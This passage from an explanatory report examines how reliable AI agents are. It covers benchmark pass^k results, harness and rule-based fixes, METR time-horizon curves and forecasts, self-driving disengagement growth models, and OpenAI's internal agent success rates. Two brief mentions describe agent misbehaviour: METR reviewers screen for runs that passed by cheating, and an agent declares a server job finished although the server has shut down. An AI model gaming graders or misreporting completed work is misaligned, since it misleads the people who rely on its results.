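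By contrast, *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gives no sign that the newer model was more reliable at audit work. It gave eleven models the records of invented companies and asked them to complete the documents that junior auditors prepare. An agent might have to trace a recorded sale to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping confirmation. Human auditors helped to write about ten checks for each document, and an agent had to pass all of them. Sol and Astra both succeeded on 44% of single attempts. Sol completed eight tasks on all eight attempts and Astra completed six tasks that consistently, a difference that could easily be chance.

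The best model in the audit test, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 69% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 44%. If its chance of success had been 69% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 5%. So most of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, a kind of weakness that developers can list and try to repair.

Results on the finite element programs were mixed. Astra improved on Sol in both single and repeated attempts. Google's upgrade from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon raised the success rate on single attempts from 80.0% to 82.4%. It also raised pass@3 from 87.6% to 95.9%, so the new model could solve more problems if someone picked out the correct program from three attempts. But it was no better at getting all three right, with pass^3 slipping from 71.8% to 71.2%. Hamdi and colleagues used only 17 tasks, too few to detect a small change in either direction.

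Pass^k also exaggerates some kinds of progress. Suppose each generation halves an agent's failure rate, and the rate is the same on every task:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Success rate | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| pass^20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% |

Failures halve steadily, but the success rate in the second row climbs more and more slowly, while pass^20 in the third row rises sharply after the first generation. Read alone, the second row would suggest that progress was slowing, and the third might suggest a breakthrough. A forecaster fitting a growth curve should therefore start with the failure rate, which is what the classical models describe.

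### More repeated success from the same model

Developers can also make an agent more reliable by changing the software around the model. Hamdi and colleagues tested six models in three ways. In the first, the model wrote each program in a single response and could not run it. In the other two, a harness let the model run and correct its code before submitting it. SimpleAgent is a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and OpenHands is a general-purpose harness with many more tools. The table gives pass^3.

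| Model | Single response | OpenHands | SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 30.6% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 27.1% | 53.5% |

On these tasks, the OpenHands harness raised Sol's pass^3 by 20 points, slightly more than the 16 points gained by replacing Sol with Astra, a newer-generation model, without any harness. But the same harness made Kimi K3 perform worse, partly because the model used up its budget before submitting anything. On one task, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five single responses but ran out of budget in all five attempts with OpenHands.

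The highest pass^3 score, 88.8%, came from having Astra write the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 test them. Answering alone in a single response, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. Fable could run Astra's program but could not see its source code, so it was less likely to repeat Astra's mistakes. The experiment was exploratory, and the pair had tools that neither model had when answering alone.

A more targeted approach is to write a rule for each common failure. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) describe an agent that sets up a server, checks that it responds and declares the job finished. The server then shuts down with the agent's session, so the grader finds nothing running. When an agent is about to stop in this situation, their software tells it to restart the server in a separate session and check it again. Other rules make the agent copy a damaged database before opening it, or compare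 a file with the original after editing it.

They tested sets of these rules on 87 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, with two attempts at each. Without the rules, Sol succeeded on both attempts for 56 tasks and at least once for 75. With them, it succeeded on both attempts for 64 and at least once for 76. So the rules hardly increased the number of tasks Sol could do, but they made it more reliable on those tasks. Two cheaper models from the same family also improved, by three and five tasks.

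Agarwal and Jain tested whether the benefit came from what the rules told the agent or simply from interrupting it. They ran several versions of the agent in random order on the 14 tasks that their rules for GPT-5.6 Terra were designed to cover. The agent succeeded on 17 of 28 attempts with the real rules, 11 without any rules, and 10 when it received a vague request to review its work at the same moments. The difference between the real rules and the vague request was 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46. A second test gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

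This evidence is promising but not independent, because Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs these rules. They also wrote the rules after studying failures on tasks from the same benchmark, so the results do not show how well the rules would work on new tasks. Sol's rules intervened on nearly every task and raised its costs by 48%.

These rules are the closest thing in this research to an ordinary software repair. An engineer sees a failure, finds its cause and adds a fix without changing the model's weights. A record of such fixes would suit a classical growth model much better than a series of retrained models does. But real products get both fixes and new models at once. If a company upgrades its model and its harness in the same month and the failure rate falls, it can't tell from that fall alone which change was responsible, or whether the improvement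 will last when the next model arrives.

### Could 15 models reveal a growth curve?

Rabanser and colleagues calculate that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the linear trend in their preprint continued. They reject this forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If developers put in the same effort every year, unreliability would then fall exponentially, like the failure intensity in the Goel–Okumoto model. Their assumption of equal difficulty is a reasonable guess, but they did not derive it from their data.

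The data could hardly have shown whether agent reliability follows a software growth curve. If the shortfall in the reliability score fell from 0.30 to 0.15 in two years, for example, at least three curves would pass through both points: a straight line, an exponential, and the slower decline of the Musa–Okumoto model.

| Curve | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Shortfall reaches 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
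| Straight line | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0 | after 4 years |
| Exponential | 0.30 | 0.212 | 0.15 | 0.075 | after 16 years |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.15 | 0.100 | after about 600 years |

Over the two years of data, the curves never differ by much more than 0.025, but the scores of individual agents vary far more. For example, three agents in the tracker with accuracies between 49% and 53% have overall reliability scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80. Showing which curve the agents follow would require many more agents, or much less variation between them.

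The 15 models come from three companies and include cheap models as well as flagships, so they are not a series of 15 generations. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash each appear in two versions. Almost any growth curve with two adjustable parameters can pass exactly through two improving scores, so two scores are too few to test such a curve. Combining all the companies' models gives more data points, but it assumes that an improvement by Google is the next step after one by Anthropic.

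The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. With 26 τ-bench tasks, a 75% success rate has a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points. Running each task more often would help little, because most of this error comes from the choice of tasks. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are more precise, but the full error would apply to a forecast for other kinds of airline request.

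A growth curve for AI agents also has no obvious horizontal axis. Software engineers plot failures against hours of testing because testing leads to repairs. The Princeton charts use release dates, but the number of months between two models is a poor measure of how many failures their developers found and tried to fix. Wood's forecasts for one release at Tandem went badly wrong when he used calendar time, even though he knew that people were testing the same program throughout.

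Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to measure reliability in the classical sense of the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. They argue that engineers cannot yet apply this definition to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or which conditions a guarantee should cover. An overall score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time. They compare the field to software engineering before it had reliability growth models, when engineers were still learning to count defects.

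A better test would run at least five or six generations of one company's models on the same large set of private tasks, with a fixed harness, and count failures per attempt. The study by Li and colleagues comes closest in size, but its OpenAI series includes only three models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Repeated success rose faster between the second and third models than between the first and second. This fits a steady exponential fall in failures, but it also fits the early part of an S-shaped curve that is about to level off.

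## Success rates by task length, and the forecasts built on them

METR has a much longer series of results than the Princeton group, with models going back to 2019. It estimates how long a task can get before an agent's chance of success drops to 50% or 80%, rather than publishing a failure rate for a fixed set of tasks. Many forecasts of AI progress start from these estimates.

### From human task times to a time horizon

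METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version of the task set that METR used until this year, with about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

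Each agent then attempts every task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, after which reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. Task length is based on human time, so a two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours, even though agents usually finish several times faster.

The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives the chance of success as

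p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β).

An agent with h = 2 hours and β = 1 would therefore have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

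By 2026 the best agents were nearing the limit of what the available tasks could measure. METR warned in May that the suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a looser estimate of the tasks' length, about a working week.

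METR acknowledges that the update has limits. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and the suite has too few tasks requiring judgment to predict how fast agents will improve at them. One of those tasks was to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research, and no model designed a good enough one. Faisal also cites an analysis of companies' internal data that implies far shorter horizons on employees' everyday work.

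### Has the gap between 50% and 80% changed?

Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's software penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had also generally lowered 80% horizons.

The table shows horizons for four models. tdo (2025) relayed the figures for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out. Only the last row includes the correction.

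| Model | Date of figures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | February 2026 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| o3 | August 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 11 |

On these figures, the gap has widened. Opus 4.6 can do half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, but it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about an hour or less.

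It would be a mistake to read much into this, because the ratio depends heavily on a few easy tasks.

METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The altered agent is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, reducing the ratio between them to a little over 4. The real agent's occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve, making its predicted success rates too high for long tasks.

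Some evidence also suggests that the agents share one slope, β. METR tried a dozen or so ways of fitting the data and tested each on tasks left out of the fit. Giving every agent the same β produced the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. A common β makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every agent, so the data do not establish that the ratio has changed, even though the published figures differ by a factor of two.

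### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

An 80% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. This would require β to stay constant, because the formula gives every horizon as h multiplied by a number that depends only on β and the chosen threshold. With β constant, the 99% horizon doubles when h doubles.

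The two trends that METR compares are not independent, though. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that both come from the same two-parameter curve, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very hard tasks. Similar trends at 50% and 80% therefore support the argument less than two separate measurements would.

Nguyen and Fithian's results raise a second problem. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For AI agents, difficulty was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent whose 50% horizon is many hours long may have a 99% horizon in the flat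 stretch or below it. A modest improvement could then raise its 99% horizon quickly from 2 minutes to 30, after which growth would slow, while the 50% horizon rose steadily throughout.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take a much larger test. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

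Without such a test, one can only extend the fitted curve, and the result is extremely sensitive to performance on short tasks. The logistic curve implies a 99% horizon of less than 20 seconds for the real Opus 4.6 and about four minutes for the altered version that passes every short task.

### Constant or falling hazard

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

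p = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

Gus Hamilton tested this idea on METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter, k:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. (The same mathematical form appears among the software growth curves, but there t is the amount of testing and here it is the length of one task.)

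Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every AI model. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He was persuaded because the estimates for all the models were on the same side of 1. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

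The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have changed little, whereas the human figure is about 0.37. Nearly all the progress has come from changes in the other parameter, which stretches the curve towards longer tasks. The table shows what the different shapes imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
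|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A low k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. An agent with k = 0.6 is less likely to finish a short task than Ord's first formula implied, which matters most to anyone who needs high reliability.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon. Hamilton's estimate of k was instead about the same as for other AI agents, which puzzled Ord. He suspects that there is too little data on any individual model to say why.

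### What a 27-hour horizon could mean at 99%

To find the length of task that an agent completes with probability p, one can turn the Weibull formula round:

t = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k).

For p = 0.99, log₂(1/p) is 0.0145. With h = 27 hours and a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes. With k = 0.6, log₂(1/p) is raised to the power 1/k, or 1.67, and the horizon drops to about 84 seconds.

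The last column of the next table uses METR's logistic curve, with its slope chosen to match the Weibull curve at 80%. (Ord calls this curve log-logistic, because it is logistic in the logarithm of task length.)

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 h | 27 h | 27 h |
| 80% | 8 h 42 min | 4 h 5 min | 4 h 5 min |
| 90% | 4 h 6 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 21 min |
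| 99% | 23 min | 84 s | 3 min |

These are illustrations, not measurements. They assume that a curve shape estimated from earlier models still holds, and that one smooth curve describes tasks lasting from a minute to several days.

The choice between the last two curves can matter more than the table shows. Ord reports that the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. The gap in the table is only about a factor of two because both curves pass through the same 80% point, which curves fitted separately to the same data need not do. If the twentyfold gap applied to the 27-hour agent, a 99% horizon of 84 seconds on the Weibull curve would correspond to 28 minutes on the log-logistic curve.

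Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right. A company deciding whether an agent can handle ten-minute jobs without supervision would get opposite answers from estimates of 84 seconds and 28 minutes.

### Two curves that both fall

A falling hazard is different from reliability growth, though the two sound similar. The next table gives hazard rates for two imaginary agents, both with k = 0.6. Task time means the time a human would take, as in METR's data.

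| Expected failures per hour of task time | After 6 minutes | After 1 hour | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, 3-hour horizon | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Newer agent, 27-hour horizon | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Along each row, the hazard falls as the task gets longer, but nobody has repaired anything, so the agent will start its next task with the same high hazard. Down each column, the hazard falls because a newer agent has replaced the older one, and only this decline resembles reliability growth.

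Even the fall along a row may not happen within any single task. METR compares tasks of different lengths and records whether the agent passed, but not when it went wrong. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1.9 failures an hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1. The average hazard starts at 1 failure an hour. Each run's hazard stays constant, but after two hours the average among runs that have not yet failed is about 0.15, because nearly all of those runs are on the easier tasks.

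GPT-5's results make this explanation plausible, since it always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. The same arithmetic makes software failures less frequent when testers remove the frequent faults first, although the hard tasks only drop out of the average and remain just as hard.

### The trend beside a growth curve

Comparing METR's trend with a software growth curve requires converting horizons back into failure rates on a fixed kind of task. With k = 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts the hazard at every point by 34%, because 2^(−0.6) is 0.66. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the hazard halves every 6 months, an exponential decline like that of failure intensity in the Goel–Okumoto model.

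This also helps explain why METR reports rapid progress while the Princeton study found only small gains in reliability. Doubling the horizon is a large change on METR's chart, but on a fixed set of short tasks the same improvement removes only a third of the failures.

A Musa–Okumoto curve can start with the same hazard and the same rate of decline, but the decline then slows. The table shows both curves for an agent that starts with a 27-hour horizon.

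| Months from now | Failures on one-hour tasks, exponential | Failures on one-hour tasks, Musa–Okumoto | 50% horizon, exponential | 50% horizon, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 27 h | 27 h |
| 6 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 86 h | 65 h |
| 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 272 h | 115 h |
| 24 | 0.6% | 2.5% | about 2,700 h | about 250 h |

After six months, the horizons differ by less than METR's usual margin of error, which is about a factor of two in each direction. After two years, they differ by a factor of 11. The same problem arose with the two software curves, which agreed until week 20 and then diverged.

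So far METR's trend has shown no sign of the slower curve, and if anything, progress has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, with 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months).

Classical growth models cannot easily produce a shortening doubling time. In Miller's family of models, the remaining faults are increasingly the rare ones, so the percentage by which failure intensity falls each month can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow. A shortening doubling time means that it has grown. One possible reason for the mismatch is that calendar time is the wrong axis. If developers use more computing power and do more training each month, a curve that slows when plotted against effort could still speed up when plotted against dates.

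METR rejects an S-shaped curve for the horizons because it sees no slowdown in them. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but there may still be one.

### How far the trend can be trusted

In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler) tested how much METR's results depend on the figures for how long each task takes a human. METR treats these figures as exact. ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in them, failed human attempts, and tasks that no human had completed.

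The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human completion time were recorded as twice its true value, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it can change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data. METR's note on limitations adds that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

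A rough calculation shows that an error in the latest horizon estimate affects a short recent trend more than a long one. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, and reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took 8.7 doublings, or one every 5 months. If the true final figure were half as long, the doubling time would rise only to 5.7 months. From GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, reaching 27 hours took 3.6 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Halving the final figure would lengthen that doubling time to nearly 6 months and remove most of the apparent speed-up.

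Later measurements have also tested the trend as a forecast. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour and METR's estimated doubling time was 7 months. Extending that line to November 2026 would have predicted about 7 hours, far less than METR measured that month on its new tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did better by assuming that progress might have sped up. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the results for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November result falls within her original range, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

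Longer-range forecasts depend almost entirely on which trend continues. In its original paper, METR predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach that length in about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in mid-2028 if it doubled every 7 months. Some forecasters also expect each doubling to take less time than the last. METR notes that in one such forecast, by the AI Futures Project, changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

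*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to METR's results. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly, so the existing data cannot show which one is right.

Forecasts of high reliability are uncertain about both the trend and the starting point. If the 99% horizon is 23 minutes today and doubles every 3.6 months, agents will complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time by about April 2027. If it is 84 seconds today and doubles at the same rate, they will reach that level in July 2028.

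## Failure records from self-driving cars and agents in use

METR tests agents on tasks it picked partly because it can check the answers. Records from systems in use cover whatever people asked for, in conditions no tester designed. Statisticians have fitted software reliability growth curves to one such record, which covers self-driving cars in California.

California lets companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. The companies must report how far each car drove each month and every disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed or the driver thinks it unsafe to go on. Until December 2017 the reports gave only monthly totals of disengagements, but since then they have given the date of each one.

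### Growth curves for four car companies

Hong and colleagues used the reports of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies' 482 cars drove 4.3 million miles and disengaged 479 times. In their model, all of a company's cars have the same disengagement rate per thousand miles, and that rate changes over time.

They tried three formulas for that rate (Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and compared them with a spline, a flexible curve fitted without assumptions about faults. The table gives each curve's AIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. A difference of less than about 2 means little. The last column shows the approximate rate at the start and end of the two years, calculated from the best of the three formulas.

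| Company | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2769.8 | 2769.7 | 2770.6 | 2756.2 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 2051.3 | 2047.4 | 2048.3 | 2046.1 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 499.8 | 504.6 | 498.7 | 479.7 | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 687.7 | 689.6 | 689.4 | 688.8 | 0.6 throughout |

Hong and colleagues concluded that Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI had improved and that Zoox had not. For Zoox, the best-fitting Musa–Okumoto curve had a decay parameter of zero, which makes it a straight line.

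Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. At that distance, one disengagement every ten days gives a rate of 10 per thousand miles. None of the three formulas fit Pony AI's record well, and the spline fit it much better than any of them.

For the other companies, the formulas described the past reasonably well, but the data was not enough to determine which formula was right. For Waymo, the AIC scores of Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto differ by less than 0.1. Yet the Gompertz curve implies that a car driving a thousand miles a day would disengage about 60 times in the two years and only about 26 more times ever, while the Musa–Okumoto curve sets no limit on the total. The Waymo data therefore resemble the invented software example, in which two curves agreed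 until week 20.

The test for a bad fit is also weak when the fleet is small. Hong and colleagues checked whether each formula stayed inside a 95% band around the spline, and every formula did for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. But in simulations the band became accurate only at around 200 cars, and Zoox had 32.

This analysis has two further limits for a company trying to forecast the reliability of its next software version. The reports don't include the software version each car was running, so a single smooth curve covers all of the company's updates. The curve also has the rate falling with the date rather than with miles driven, so a fleet parked for six months would appear to improve as much as one driven every day.

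Hong and colleagues fitted each curve to the full two years and did not hold back any months to test a forecast. Their results can therefore help show whether growth curves describe past failures, but not whether they predict later ones. They mention an earlier paper, Merkel's *Software reliability growth models predict autonomous vehicle disengagement events* (2018), which used monthly totals from 2015 to 2017.

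### How noise changed the verdict on Waymo

In 2026, Pan and colleagues went back to the same reports with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month, and assumed that

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt).

If β is negative, the rate per mile falls by the same percentage every month. This is the exponential decline of the Goel–Okumoto model, with time measured in months.

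Ranking the companies by disengagements per mile gives a very different order from ranking them by raw counts. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies, 224, and Pony AI had the fewest, 43. But Waymo's cars drove 14 times as far as Pony AI's, so its rate was much lower. Zoox had only 58 disengagements but the highest rate of the four.

The other adjustment is for overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than a Poisson process allows. If a company expects 10 disengagements a month, a Poisson process gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. Pan and colleagues measured the actual variation with

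φ = [sum of (observed − expected)² / expected] / degrees of freedom,

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. A Poisson process gives a φ of about 1. When φ is 2, the standard deviation for an expected 10 rises to about 4.5, and an engineer needs twice as much data to reach the same precision.

The table converts their monthly slopes into changes over 24 months.

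| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | φ | Estimated change in rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 2.03 | −40% | −72% to +28% |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 1.09 | −82% | −90% to −69% |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 2.99 | −97% | more than −99% to −78% |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 1.12 | +21% | −59% to +258% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo may have improved too, but the limits on its estimated change include zero. If Pan and colleagues had relied on the Poisson assumption, those limits would have run from −64% to +1%, which a manager might have read as progress. They recommend that Waymo keep monitoring rather than report an improvement.

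The estimate for Zoox is flat, but its limits are so wide that the rate could have fallen by more than half or more than tripled.

The two analyses differ on Waymo partly because their formulas allow different curve shapes. With Hong and colleagues' published parameters, Waymo's Gompertz curve rises from about 0.08 to 0.09 disengagements per thousand miles in the first eight months, then falls to about 0.06. A formula with one constant slope cannot fit both the rise and the fall, so it averages them into a gentle decline. The Gompertz parameters are uncertain enough that the early rise may not be real.

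Hong and colleagues tested for differences between Waymo's cars and found almost none, so the extra variation probably came from whole months being unusually good or bad. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in the fleet or its routes as possible causes. A software update sent to every car at once would have the same effect, and so would a new model behind a company's AI agents.

### A disengagement is not a crash

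Disengagements are a convenient measure because they are more common than crashes, and because it is often hard to say who was responsible for a crash. But they depend on the driver as well as the car. Suppose a company's cars make 20 risky moves in 100,000 miles and the drivers take over in 15 of them. If the company then tells its drivers to be less nervous and they take over in only 8, the disengagement rate falls by almost half, even though the cars still make just as many risky moves and the drivers correct fewer of them.

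Pan and colleagues point out that the measure also misses hazardous behaviour when nobody takes over. They advise against adding crashes and disengagements together unless the model accounts for severity. Otherwise, a company that cut its disengagements from 100 to 50 but had two crashes instead of one would appear to have nearly halved its failures.

Disengagements also can't be counted in driverless service, where the measure would be most useful, because a car with nobody at the wheel cannot hand control to a driver. To predict driverless crashes from a falling disengagement curve, the company would have to assume some relationship between past takeovers and future crashes. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhao, Strigini and others that used a conservative Bayesian method to estimate the rates of crashes and deaths directly.

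The same problem arises whenever a person supervises an AI agent. When an employee stops an agent from emailing the wrong customer, what the employee writes down determines whether the prevented failure appears in the log.

### A classifier that retrains under attack

Cars on the road change for many reasons at once, but in a laboratory researchers can control both the retraining and the conditions that cause failures. Faddi and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Their data are in DR-AIR, a public collection of AI reliability data described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025).

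Faddi and colleagues used two methods to alter images so that they would fool the classifier. FGSM changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, and PGD does the same in several smaller steps. The researchers counted each misclassified image in an attacked batch as a failure. They recorded the number of failures and the change in accuracy as the classifier continued training under attack.

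Pan and colleagues then fitted software growth models that included the conditions of each run, such as the strength of the alterations, the mix of the two attacks and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. They reported that including these conditions helped the curves follow the number of failures.

Suppose a classifier misreads 200 of every 1,000 strongly altered images and 60 of every 1,000 weakly altered ones. If researchers test it on strongly altered images in the morning and weakly altered ones in the afternoon, the failure rate falls by 70% even though the classifier has not improved. A model that includes the strength of the alterations can separate this effect from real improvement.

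This growth model was fitted to an AI system that was actually retrained, which makes it relevant to model generations. But accuracy in the experiment could fall and then recover, whereas the classical curves assume that repairs reduce failures on average. Forecasting would also require knowing what future attacks will look like, and a company that puts a classifier on the internet can't choose them as Faddi and colleagues did.

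A different experiment tested the assumption that failures are independent. Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) added errors to the software of a simulated self-driving car, in the parts that detect objects in two and three dimensions and the part that works out where the car is. In their model, each part has a failure intensity of its own plus an extra amount triggered by recent errors in the others:

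λ_m = (part m's own intensity) + (sum of the intensities triggered by the other parts).

Modeling the parts' errors as linked fitted better than modeling each part's errors separately. An agent's errors would be linked in the same way if it misread an order number, looked up the wrong customer and then refunded the wrong card.

### How often agents succeed inside OpenAI

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, so they have records of agents doing real work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks had generally risen between January and July, for tasks of several different lengths. A follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), brought the figures up to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of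 tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

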